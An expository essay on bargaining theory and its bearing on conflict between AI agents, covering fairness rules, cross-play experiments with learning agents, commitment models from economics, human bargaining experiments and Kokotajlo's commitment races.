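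Their simplest game is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the game of two concert-goers with different favourite composers. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are efficient equilibria. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, where the payoffs total 5 rather than 4. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2 rather than 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select a coin toss that the two players can see, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin would satisfy every impartial rule, which is why Stastny and colleagues concentrated on the asymmetric version.

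Fairness rules exclude some equilibria here, but the deals that remain can still cause conflict. For example, if the two concerts were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would select the second, and player 2 could hardly defend insisting on it.

Excess generosity is harmless only when the parties can leave part of the prize unclaimed, as they can when dividing ten units. In this game the players have to choose the same concert, so they can clash by being too generous. If player 1 generously picks Stravinsky and player 2 generously picks Bach, they sit in different halls and both get nothing, just as they would if each had insisted on its own favourite.

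Stastny and colleagues trained agents by two methods already known to produce cooperation. One was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns next. Agents that ignore this tend to always defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects surprising results from AI research, recounts that LOLA agents instead learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and defecting only after the other player has defected. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that LOLA assumes knowledge of the other agent's learning rule and considers only the immediate effect on that agent. Rival developers would probably not know the learning rules of each other's agents.

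The other method was approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It trains an agent to cooperate and to punish, and the agent switches to punishing when it detects that its partner has stopped cooperating. The original version defined cooperation by the utilitarian rule. Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose any welfare function, which is a formula that scores outcomes for both players together. They used the utilitarian total and an inequality-averse score, which subtracts from that total a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

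They then compared self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they meet agents from separate training runs. The Center on Long-Term Risk had argued earlier in 2021 that researchers should judge learning methods by cross-play, because separate runs simulate agents from different developers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents did no worse in cross-play than in self-play, as the Center had already reported. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse in cross-play when both followed the same rule, and much worse when they followed different rules.

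The LOLA agents in the concert game became incompatible without anyone giving them a fairness rule. Each pair learned to attend the same concert, but some pairs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, so agents from different pairs often went to different concerts. Rival developers might therefore produce incompatible agents without considering what is fair, and neither company's internal tests would reveal the problem.

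The clearest numbers come from a more elaborate game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. They can take a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Each can also take a coin of its own colour alone. Under the utilitarian rule, both always go for the cooperation coin. Under the inequality-averse rule, the agent that gains less from it may occasionally take a coin of its own colour instead. On Stastny and colleagues' scale, 1 is the best possible outcome under one of the two rules and 0 is complete breakdown. Separately trained amTFT agents scored 0.82 when both were utilitarian and 0.95 when both were inequality-averse. With one of each, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent followed which rule.

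Stastny and colleagues do not dwell on this difference, but it seems to resemble the ten-unit example. If the agent that gains less follows the inequality-averse rule, it takes extra coins, which its utilitarian partner treats as theft and punishes. If the rules are swapped, the agent that gains less never takes the extra coins its partner would have allowed, so there is nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents mistaking behaviour for defection when it followed another impartial rule.

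The size of the collapse depends partly on their choices. They changed amTFT so that an agent punished its partner by making the partner's reward as low as possible, rather than just acting selfishly as in the original version. A gentler punishment might have left more than 0.12. They also discarded concert-game runs in which agents trained on the utilitarian rule learned the egalitarian outcome. With LOLA in the coin game, nearly all the agents turned out roughly egalitarian, so those labelled utilitarian differed only slightly and clashed little more than the others. But the basic finding does not depend on these details, because under the rules of the concert game, two agents that each insist on a different concert get nothing.

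### Would real developers choose different rules?

Nobody seems to have repeated the cross-play experiment with rival fairness rules in current language models, but researchers still build different rules into their systems. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) describes a negotiation aid designed to propose Nash's solution. The reason given is that a model trained to imitate past agreements would also reproduce the unequal power and biases behind them.

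*Fairness over Equality* (2026) argues that rewarding agents for equal payoffs works badly when their roles differ, because an agent in a less rewarding role may defect to close the gap even though its partner is cooperating fully. It proposes measuring each agent's reward against the lowest and highest it could have got. In the ten-unit example, equalizing this measure gives each player two thirds of its best possible payoff, which is Kalai and Smorodinsky's division. If player 1's company adopted this design and player 2's adopted the Nash aid, the two agents' claims on the ten units would total 11.67.

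Other designers have not settled on either rule. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) introduces a new one and compares it with Nash's and with Kalai and Smorodinsky's on a task in which ten agents arrange themselves in space, some wanting to be close together and others far apart. All three rules produced reasonable formations but balanced the agents' interests differently, and according to the paper, none is strictly better than the others.

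Language models may also behave as if they followed a rule that no designer chose. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two language-model agents that valued the outcome differently behaved symmetrically as long as the difference was small, even though one of them could have gotten a higher payoff by acting otherwise. When the difference grew large, they abruptly switched to acting in their own interest. Testing such an agent only in fairly even disputes would therefore mislead a developer about what it would demand in a lopsided one.

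Even models from the same company can differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study of Meta's Llama models, now several generations old, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Llama 2 was more cooperative and forgiving than people are, while Llama 3 exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated. That game has only one sensible way to cooperate, so the study provides no direct evidence about rival fairness rules, but it suggests that a new training run can change how a model treats its partner.

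### Flexibility and its price

A natural answer is to build agents that can follow more than one rule. Stastny and colleagues call such agents norm-adaptive. They modified amTFT so that the designer supplies a set of acceptable rules. The agent starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent draws again at random from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that it classes as real defection. In the coin game, separately trained agents then scored as follows:

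| One agent accepts | Other agent: utilitarian only | Other agent: inequality-averse only | Other agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making just one agent flexible recovered most of the lost score. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the inequality-averse agent became flexible, and to 0.91 when only the utilitarian one did. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. But flexibility could also lower the score. A utilitarian agent scored 0.69 with a flexible partner, compared with 0.82 with another utilitarian.

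The greater drawback is that other agents can exploit an agent that accepts either rule. It will follow the inequality-averse rule whenever it meets an agent that accepts only that rule. In the concert game, player 1 would then get 2 instead of 4. No agent is likely to reach good deals with everyone and also be safe from exploitation, and Stastny and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this.

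In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is its best reply to the other's. So if player 2 follows its part of the egalitarian equilibrium, player 1 can get no more than 2. If player 1 follows its part of the utilitarian equilibrium, player 2 can get no more than 1. Two agents that insist on these rules can therefore get (2, 1) at best, which is worse for both than tossing a coin. To do better against a wide range of partners, an agent has to make concessions to them. Its strategy is then no longer part of an equilibrium, and a partner that knows this can profit by refusing to make concessions itself.

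Bargaining partners may learn extortion without being taught it. *AI Finds A Way* describes a successor to LOLA whose agents, trained to influence how their opponents learn, discovered extortion strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma that human theorists had identified only within the past fifteen years. Language models may be tempting targets for such strategies. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, whereas statistical agents built to maximise their gains often refused. People made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness. Total gains could look similar even when the bargainers behaved very differently, so a developer who measured only the total could miss that its agent was conceding too easily.

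The developers must therefore choose how flexible to make their agents. Suppose each can build a firm agent, which accepts only the rule that favours its owner, or a flexible one, which accepts either rule. In the concert game, two firm agents get 0 each. If only player 1's agent is firm, the payoffs are 4 and 1, and if only player 2's is firm, they are 2 and 2. If both are flexible and equally likely to settle on either concert, the payoffs average 3 and 1.5, ignoring the rounds they lose before they agree. Each developer does best by building the opposite type of agent from the one it expects the other to build. This is another game of Chicken, played between the developers before their agents meet.

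## How binding demands turn disagreement into conflict

Two parties whose demands add up to more than the total available can still avoid war if either lowers its demand. Suppose A demands 0.70 of the disputed territory and B demands 0.45, so that together they demand 0.15 too much. If B concedes, it gets 0.30, which is better than the 0.25 it expects from war. If A concedes, it gets 0.55, which is better than the 0.50 it expects from war. They may argue for a long time about who should concede, but each would rather concede than fight. Once both have bound themselves to their demands, neither can concede, and they go to war.

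### Why a party would tie its own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explained what a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Inside a bargaining range, each side would accept less than it is asking for, and the other side knows this, so a demand alone is not convincing. But if one side visibly cannot retreat, the other must choose between accepting the demand and losing the deal.

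In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, promising to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house at that price. The bet helps him by making any higher price worse for him than not buying the house.

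The tactic can fail. The seller might offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet therefore binds the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach. The commitments in Schelling's more realistic examples are even weaker. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials would lose their jobs if they settled for less than they demanded, and governments make public statements that leave them no room for concessions. Neither side can be sure how firmly such tactics bind anyone.

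Schelling also thought that a convincing commitment usually needs a principle behind it. It is hard to believe a union would strike for exactly $2.07½ an hour when offered $2.02¼, but easier if the higher figure follows from a cost-of-living rule. Rival fairness rules can therefore make two parties want different things and also give each a reason to hold to its demand. A player who claims 6.67 of ten units because Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule requires it has a better reason to stand firm than one who simply likes the number.

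If both parties can bind themselves, whoever does so first has the advantage, provided the other finds out in time. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where an offer becomes final as soon as its writer signs it. If both sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale, and "both are bound to incompatible positions". He described this problem more than sixty years before the AI researchers listed incompatible commitments among the causes of conflict.

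### From final demands to uncertain ones

In the Nash demand game, every demand is final because the players have no second move in which to concede. Pairs of demands that add up to exactly the amount available are still equilibria, but a player who guesses the other's demand wrong can lose a lot.

Suppose A can demand 0.70 or 0.55, and B can demand 0.45 or 0.30. A's lower demand gets it 0.55 whatever B does. Its higher demand gets it 0.70 if B makes its lower demand, but leads to a war worth 0.50 to A if B makes its higher one. A does better on average with the higher demand if it thinks B is more than 25 per cent likely to make the lower one. The threshold is the same for B. If each thinks the other is 30 per cent likely to make the lower demand, both make the higher demand and war is certain, even though each knows the other's payoffs. There is also an equilibrium in which each makes the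 higher demand with probability 0.75, and they go to war 56 per cent of the time.

Both players would want to back down after seeing the demands, but the rules do not let them. Real negotiators usually can, though it hurts their reputation or career. The economist Vincent Crawford included this in a 1982 model. After making incompatible demands, each party learns how much backing down would hurt it, but not how much it would hurt the other. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer.

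Dutta (2011) uses a simplified version of Crawford's model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. The cost of backing down is either zero, which leaves a party free to concede, or more than the whole prize, which leaves it stuck. Each party has the same probability q of getting stuck. If both are free and both concede, they settle halfway between their demands. If both stick to their demands, they get nothing.

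Take q = 0.2, and suppose player 2 demands half of a prize worth 1. By also demanding half, player 1 would get 0.50 for certain. If player 1 demands 0.60 instead, a player who turns out to be free does best to concede, and the possible results are:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Probability | Player 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| stuck | free | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| free | stuck | 0.16 | 0.50 |
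| stuck | stuck | 0.04 | 0 |

This averages 0.528, so player 1 does better by asking for more and accepting a 4 per cent risk of deadlock. The even split is therefore not an equilibrium. Dutta proved that if q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock, and that for any q there is an equilibrium in which the parties deadlock with probability q².

The parties in Crawford's model still have private information, since neither knows how much the other would lose by backing down. One could therefore attribute their conflict to the first of Fearon's causes.

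### Conflict without secrets

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2008) drops private information, so both players know all the payoffs. Before bargaining, each player can try, at a small cost, to bind itself to a demand, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one player succeeds, the other has to settle for what is left. If both succeed and their demands are incompatible, neither gets anything.

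An attempt to commit to a demand could fail because the reason behind the demand stops applying. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, give an example from climate talks. A country might insist that its share of the effort should depend on its emissions per person. If new evidence then shows that its emissions are higher than expected, its negotiators can concede.

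In a simplified version, each player can either try to commit to taking the whole prize or abstain. The prize is 1, two players who are not committed split it equally, and q is 0.8. If both players attempt, there are four possibilities:

- both succeed, with probability 0.64, and both get nothing;
- only player 1 succeeds, with probability 0.16, and gets 1;
- only player 2 succeeds, with probability 0.16, and player 1 gets nothing;
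- both fail, with probability 0.04, and each gets 0.5.

Player 1's average is 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18. If player 1 had abstained, it would have got half the prize when player 2's attempt failed and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.10. Against a rival who abstains, attempting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and abstaining is worth 0.50. Player 1's average payoffs, before the cost of attempting, are therefore:

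| | Player 2 attempts | Player 2 abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 attempts** | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| **Player 1 abstains** | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Each player does better by attempting, whatever the other does, as long as an attempt costs less than 0.08. Both therefore attempt, they end up in conflict 64 per cent of the time, and each averages 0.18 when both could have had 0.50 by abstaining. This agrees with Ellingsen and Miettinen's general result for q below 1. They repeatedly ruled out strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, and found that only one outcome survives, in which conflict occurs with probability q².

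The prize can also represent the 0.25 that A and B save by avoiding war in the territorial dispute. Each would then expect 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.045 more than from war. A would average 0.545 and B 0.295, compared with 0.625 and 0.375 if they split the savings evenly.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the players can commit to any share, but the small cost of committing keeps them from each committing to half. If player 2 tries to commit to half, player 1 gets half without committing, so it has no reason to commit. But if player 1 abstains, player 2 does better by trying to commit to the whole prize, which is worth 0.90 to it. Player 1's best reply is then to try for the whole prize too, because trying is worth 0.18 to it and abstaining only 0.10. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of compatible demands, because one of the players must be asking for half or less. Ellingsen and Miettinen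 reached similar results when committing has no cost, using a slightly stronger assumption about which strategies the players rule out.

Commitments that are more likely to hold make both players worse off. In the simplified version, when the cost of attempting is negligible, the results are:

| Probability that an attempt succeeds | Probability of conflict | Each player's average |
|---|---|---|
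| 0.20 | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.375 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.05 |

If attempts never fail, the game becomes a form of Chicken. A player whose rival is certain to commit gains nothing by committing too, and would bear the cost of the attempt only to reach deadlock. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that three outcomes survive. In two of them, one player commits and takes everything. In the third, conflict is very likely. If attempting costs 0.01 in the simplified version, each player attempts with probability 0.98, they clash about 96 per cent of the time, and each expects to gain only 0.01.

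At q = 0.8, each player correctly expects the other to attempt, and still does better by attempting. The clash therefore differs from a crash between two drivers who each wrongly expected the other to swerve. The simplified game has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so an enforceable agreement not to attempt would help, but better predictions about the other side would not. Schelling mentioned one possible agreement, in which negotiators who fear a deadlock keep their talks secret, since a public pledge binds nobody if the public never hears it.

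*Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen 2022), a review of research since 2000, presents this kind of unavoidable inefficiency as the field's key finding. However, Miettinen co-wrote the 2008 paper, and other economists have shown that the result depends heavily on how commitments fail.

### When backing down is a choice

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, an attempt to commit has the same chance of success whether a player demands 55 per cent of the prize or all of it, which makes extreme demands attractive. Dutta objected that whether a commitment holds should depend on what the parties choose to do after seeing the demands. A player who would lose a lot by conceding has more reason to stand firm, so asking for more strengthens the opponent's commitment.

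The economist Abhinay Muthoo used a related idea in a 1996 model, in which a party faces a larger penalty the further it retreats from its demand, and both sides know these penalties from the start. Commitment does not cause conflict in this model. The parties reach an efficient deal, and a party that faces higher penalties for retreating gets a larger share.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, shows why with a simpler game. Suppose a player that concedes gives up part of its demanded share and also loses an equal amount as a penalty. Player 1 demands 0.8 of the prize, hoping player 2 will accept 0.2. Player 2 demands 0.5, so the demands exceed the prize by 0.3. If player 2 conceded, it would get 0.2 and lose 0.3 to the penalty, which is worse than the zero it would get from deadlock, so it refuses. If player 1 concedes, it gets 0.5 and loses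 0.3 to the penalty, which leaves 0.2. Player 1 therefore concedes and ends up with less than if it had demanded half.

With these costs, player 1's share in equilibrium must lie between one third and two thirds. If each player loses 10 for every 1 it concedes, the range narrows to between about 0.48 and 0.52. If player 1's cost rises to 20 while player 2's stays at 10, player 1 gets between about 0.65 and 0.68. As the costs become very high, the range shrinks to a single division, in which the players' shares are proportional to their costs.

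The struggle over commitment appears to solve the problem of choosing among many possible deals, because it leads to one of them. But each player must know how large a penalty the other would face for retreating, and both must be able to retreat if they accept the penalty. Very high penalties are safe in this game only because the players foresee them and choose exactly compatible demands. If one player misjudges the other's demand or penalty, high penalties make it harder to recover.

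The 2012 game allows only one round of demands. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets the players make new demands whenever neither concedes. In every equilibrium where demands are not chosen at random, they eventually divide the whole prize. Agreement may be delayed, and in some equilibria the players start with extreme demands and soften them from round to round. Dutta models players who know each other well as never sticking to a plan that both would rather replace, and these players agree at once. As the costs of conceding become very high, they settle on a single division, which gives the two sides gains in a fixed proportion that depends on their costs and their patience. If the proportion is one to one, this is the egalitarian rule.

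Some disputes fall between these models and Ellingsen and Miettinen's. The parties make their demands without knowing how much they would lose by retreating, but they find out before they have to concede. Dutta's 2011 example is the campaign by the Indian activist Anna Hazare for an anti-corruption law. Hazare and the government made incompatible public demands, and nobody knew whom the public would support. Opinion polls and rallies soon showed that Hazare would lose far more credibility than the government by retreating, and the government backed down.

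These costs may take any value from zero to more than the prize, with each party observing them with a small error. In that case, a clash is impossible in equilibrium if both parties face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. However, if the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, there is always an equilibrium with a risk of deadlock, even though both parties can see the costs before deciding.

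A politician who would lose some votes by retreating seems closer to the first case. An AI system that has altered its own code so that it cannot accept less than a certain share seems closer to the second, because it has either bound itself or failed to. If so, the more reassuring models apply better to the disputes that scholars of war have studied than to the ones that worry AI researchers.

### More than two parties

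With three or more parties, much depends on whether a deal needs everyone's consent. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, a group bargains over how to divide a prize, for as many rounds as it needs. At the start of each round, every member can announce the smallest share it will accept. Each announcement either binds its maker for that round or fails, independently of the others. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division, and the group votes.

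When the vote has to be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes the most aggressive demand possible and hopes that the others' commitments will fail. With three members, they can reach a deal only if at least two of the three commitments fail. If each commitment holds with probability 0.8, this happens in about 10 per cent of rounds, so a deal takes almost ten rounds on average. A peaceful equilibrium can also exist, but only if commitments are reliable enough. Otherwise, a member is tempted to demand more in order to profit if someone else's commitment fails. The reliability needed rises with the number of members, so larger groups find it harder to avoid delay.

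This delay disappears once the group can decide without one of its members. The proposer then needs only enough votes to pass the proposal and leaves out whoever demands the most, so members lower their demands to avoid being excluded. Miettinen and Vanberg found that even a rule requiring all but one member to agree leads to an immediate deal.

They wrote with bodies such as the European Union and NATO in mind, where a single government can block a decision. One of their examples is the Turkish president's public demands over Finland's and Sweden's applications to join NATO. But this remedy does not work for two parties, because both must consent to any deal. The remedy also requires the outvoted member to accept the result. If a state or an AI system can respond to exclusion by fighting, the others still need its consent in practice, whatever the voting rule.

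### What people do when they can commit

Few economists have tested these models on people. No experiment seems to have tested the 2008 prediction directly by giving both sides commitments that sometimes fail. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) comes fairly close with an experiment on 288 students in Jena, Germany, but the commitments in it always held. No experiment seems to have let language-model agents bind themselves while bargaining.

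Pairs of students divided 12 euros. One student, the proposer, offered a division, and the other, the responder, accepted it or turned it down. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Chlaß and Miettinen compared three versions of this game:

- neither student could commit beforehand;
- the responder could first commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen amount;
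- both could commit at the same moment to a minimum share.

Each student played one version for 16 rounds, with a different partner every time.

A purely self-interested responder who alone could commit should have insisted on 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 euros he or she would have received from disagreement anyway. No responder did this. In the two games that allowed commitments, responders committed to demanding about 6.4 euros on average, close to an equal split. Proposers in the game without commitments were much greedier, even though their position gave them the same kind of advantage.

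When both players could commit, proposers did so even though they had nothing to gain from it, since they could wait to see the responder's commitment and then claim the rest. By the last rounds, almost every commitment on either side was for 5 or 6 euros, and the pairs nearly always agreed. In the final round, agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the game without commitments. When only the responder could commit, it was about 21 points more likely than in that game.

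Binding demands thus made these students more peaceful, the opposite of what Ellingsen and Miettinen's result might suggest. Chlaß and Miettinen think the students were returning restraint with restraint and cared about equal opportunities. The design also made agreement easier. Since commitments never failed, nobody could profit from demanding everything in the hope that the other side's commitment would fail. Half of 12 euros is also an obvious demand, and a dispute over territory may have no comparably obvious division.

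Both sides' earnings rose over the 16 rounds of the game in which both could commit, as the students gradually learned to stop making demands that clashed. The early rounds are probably a better guide to a dispute that happens only once.

Two earlier experiments that Chlaß and Miettinen describe add limited evidence. In 2001 Fershtman and Gneezy let one side bargain through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. The delegate helped whichever side sent one, much as Schelling would have expected, but the two sides could not deadlock by committing at the same time. In 2024 Chen and colleagues let responders choose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to bind the responder, but many responders chose a lower penalty.

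Chen and colleagues also varied whether responders knew about the proposer's commitment before making their own. This did not change what responders did, which suggests they gave little thought to the danger of a clash. The students in Jena were somewhat more careful. When proposers could also commit, responders asked for about 0.34 euros less than when only responders could, and they were less likely to demand more than half.

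## The race to commit first

In the dispute over territory, A can take almost the whole bargaining range if it commits before B does. If B learns that A can no longer accept less than 0.74, B has to choose between 0.26 and a war worth 0.25, so it takes 0.26. If B commits first to accepting no less than 0.49, A has to choose between 0.51 and a war worth 0.50, so it takes 0.51. Each side therefore gets 0.23 more by committing first than by committing second. If both make these commitments before learning what the other has done, they go to war, because their demands add up to 1.23 and the whole territory is worth only 1.

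In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argued that the advantage of committing first can push agents to bind themselves before they have thought properly about what to demand.

### From yielding to racing

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that consider only the consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its options arose, even if someone arranged them maliciously. It gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, and it makes threats when it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. A child who thinks only about consequences still won't hand over lunch money if doing so would bring the bully back every day. But sometimes the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for that concern to stop them.

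An agent of this kind adapts to any commitment it has learned of, so an opponent that commits first can largely control what it does. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early. Each also has a reason to wait, because studying its opponent for longer would help it choose a better demand, but the opponent may commit in the meantime.

Kokotajlo compares commitment races to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass, which makes a pot of money grow, or take the larger share and end the game. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time, but each wants to take the money one turn before the other does. A player who reasons backwards from the last turn concludes that it should take the money immediately. In a commitment race, both agents would gain if they both thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner.

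Agents that commit this early do so without knowing about each other, and their commitments may be incompatible. Kokotajlo argued that the stakes justified much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he did not claim that they were the likely outcome for advanced AI.

The two AI systems in his example, which resolve to punish bullies, can clash even if neither is greedy. Player 1 counts any demand for more than Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining solution allows as bullying, while player 2 uses Nash's solution. Suppose they later have to share the ten units from the earlier example. Player 1 claims 6.67 and regards any claim by player 2 above 3.33 as bullying. Player 2 claims 5 and regards any claim by player 1 above 5 as bullying. Each therefore sees the other as the aggressor, although both adopted their policies in self-defence.

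### What "first" means

"First" in this argument refers to the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments. Kokotajlo treats clock time as only a helpful metaphor for this order. If A commits in March and B commits in June without knowing of A's commitment, A gains nothing from having committed earlier.

The party that acts last can even win the race. If A can tell from B's design that B will bind itself in June, A may give way in March to a commitment that B hasn't made yet.

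This makes thinking about an opponent risky. If an agent predicts its opponent's demand and yields to any demand it learns of, it has in effect let the opponent commit first. It may therefore prefer to commit before making that prediction. Kokotajlo thinks this pressure is especially strong in acausal bargaining, where the parties may have no contact and each acts on predictions of the other's actions. Bluffing is impossible there because others base their decisions on an accurate view of the agent's thoughts.

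### How long the other side takes to find out

Suppose that in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, where two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, verification takes three days. If the first system locks in its demand on Monday and the second is ready to do so on Friday, the second has known about the first demand since Thursday and can settle for 40 per cent. If the second is ready on Wednesday, it locks in its own demand and discovers the clash a day later. A clash is possible only if the gap between the two commitments is shorter than the time the later system needs to verify the earlier one. (How quickly the earlier system can verify the later one makes no difference, because it can no longer change its demand.)

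Faster verification therefore helps, but racing works against it by bringing the two commitments closer together. If each system picks its moment at random within some period, the chance that neither learns of the other's demand in time is:

| Time needed to verify | Both commit within the same 30 days | Both commit within the same 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% | 56% |
| 3 days | 19% | 100% |
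| 10 days | 56% | 100% |

Cutting the verification delay from ten days to one doesn't make a clash less likely if the race also shortens the period in which both sides commit from 30 days to three. Two systems that each commit as soon as they can could clash even if verification took only seconds.

The Center also considers a solution in which each system commits to 60 per cent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. This may not work, because an opponent that knows about the exception can make a high demand and wait for the system to back down. Each system may therefore stick with a demand with no exceptions.

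### Why transparency cuts both ways

Making commitments easier to see gives the other side earlier warning. It also makes committing more advantageous, because a demand can influence only those who know about it.

Suppose two systems would share a resource equally if neither committed. Either can instead lock in a demand for 60 per cent. If the other system notices in time, it settles for 40 per cent. If it doesn't notice, they fight and both get nothing. With an 80 per cent chance that the other notices, a system that locks in its demand gets 0.8 × 60 = 48 per cent on average, less than the 50 per cent it would get by sharing. A system that expects the other not to commit therefore has no reason to commit itself.

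When the chance of noticing rises to 90 per cent, committing yields 54 per cent on average, and restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Both systems then try to commit. One time in ten, the later one fails to notice the earlier one's demand, commits to its own, and they fight. Greater transparency has raised the risk of conflict from zero to 10 per cent. Perfect transparency removes the risk, but both systems still race, because whichever commits first gets 60 per cent.

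### Would capable agents see the clash coming?

Kokotajlo argues that agents in the race gain an advantage by committing before they have thought the problem through, so even agents clever enough to rewrite their own code may not foresee the danger or choose a better commitment. They will weigh the advantage of speed against the advantage of knowing more, but will still commit sooner than is good for them collectively. When they do, they may understand the problem less well than people do now, at least in some important respects.

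Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could make more drastic commitments than people can and prove them more easily. Some would also be harder to retaliate against, and some might care less about their reputation because they didn't expect to live among other powerful agents. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible.

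He also considers whether an agent that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and be too foolish to hurt anyone. He hopes so but would not count on it. The objection seems weak, since committing early does help if the other side has not yet committed and will learn of the commitment in time.

Some people who accept the danger think agents can avoid it simply by committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one considers $5 each fair. If the other demands $6, the fair agent accepts with a probability just below five sixths. The other then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more.

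DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this works only if the opponent chooses its demand in response to the fair agent's policy, or if virtually all capable agents independently adopt the fair policy. But the fair agent refuses to adapt its own policy to the opponent's for fear of exploitation, and the opponent may refuse for the same reason. DiGiovanni finds the second condition implausible too, because agents may face high-stakes bargains long before they reach the limits of intelligence, and two agents with the same theory of rational choice can still differ in how they model a situation or what evidence they notice.

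The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent is likely to meet, so there is no single best way for all agents to eventually discover. In the game of Chicken described earlier, where each driver loses 10 in a crash, daring does better than swerving if fewer than one opponent in ten dares, and worse if more than one in ten does. Two agents that had each learned to play against opponents who nearly always swerved would both dare when they met.

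DiGiovanni contrasts bargaining with problems that greater ability helps to solve. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and better technology for making promises can help them achieve it. In Chicken, the obstacle is the other player, who wants a different outcome and may also be getting more capable.

Even so, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more kinds of opponents will accept them. An extreme demand looks worthwhile only to an agent that minds conflict unusually little or is unusually sure that others will yield. People's values may be a poor guide to how many AI systems would fit that description.

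### Would updateless agents need to race?

Updateless agents keep to the policy that looked best at the outset, which can leave them better off on average. In a standard example, a player faces a fair coin toss and someone who can reliably predict what the player would do. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. After heads, paying only loses $100, so an ordinary agent will refuse unless it has committed in advance, whereas an updateless agent pays without a commitment.

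An agent like this seems to have no reason to hurry. If its opponent has already committed, it can work out what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand and do that. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent clashes that arise only because one agent had never thought of the other's bargaining rule.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) addresses this kind of ignorance. A commitment race might push an early AI system into an updateless policy while it is still unaware of important possibilities. The post proposes that when an agent becomes aware of something new, it revise its starting beliefs and reevaluate its plan using the revised beliefs. An agent that had resolved to punish any demand for more than Nash's solution gives, before hearing of Kalai and Smorodinsky's, could then reconsider.

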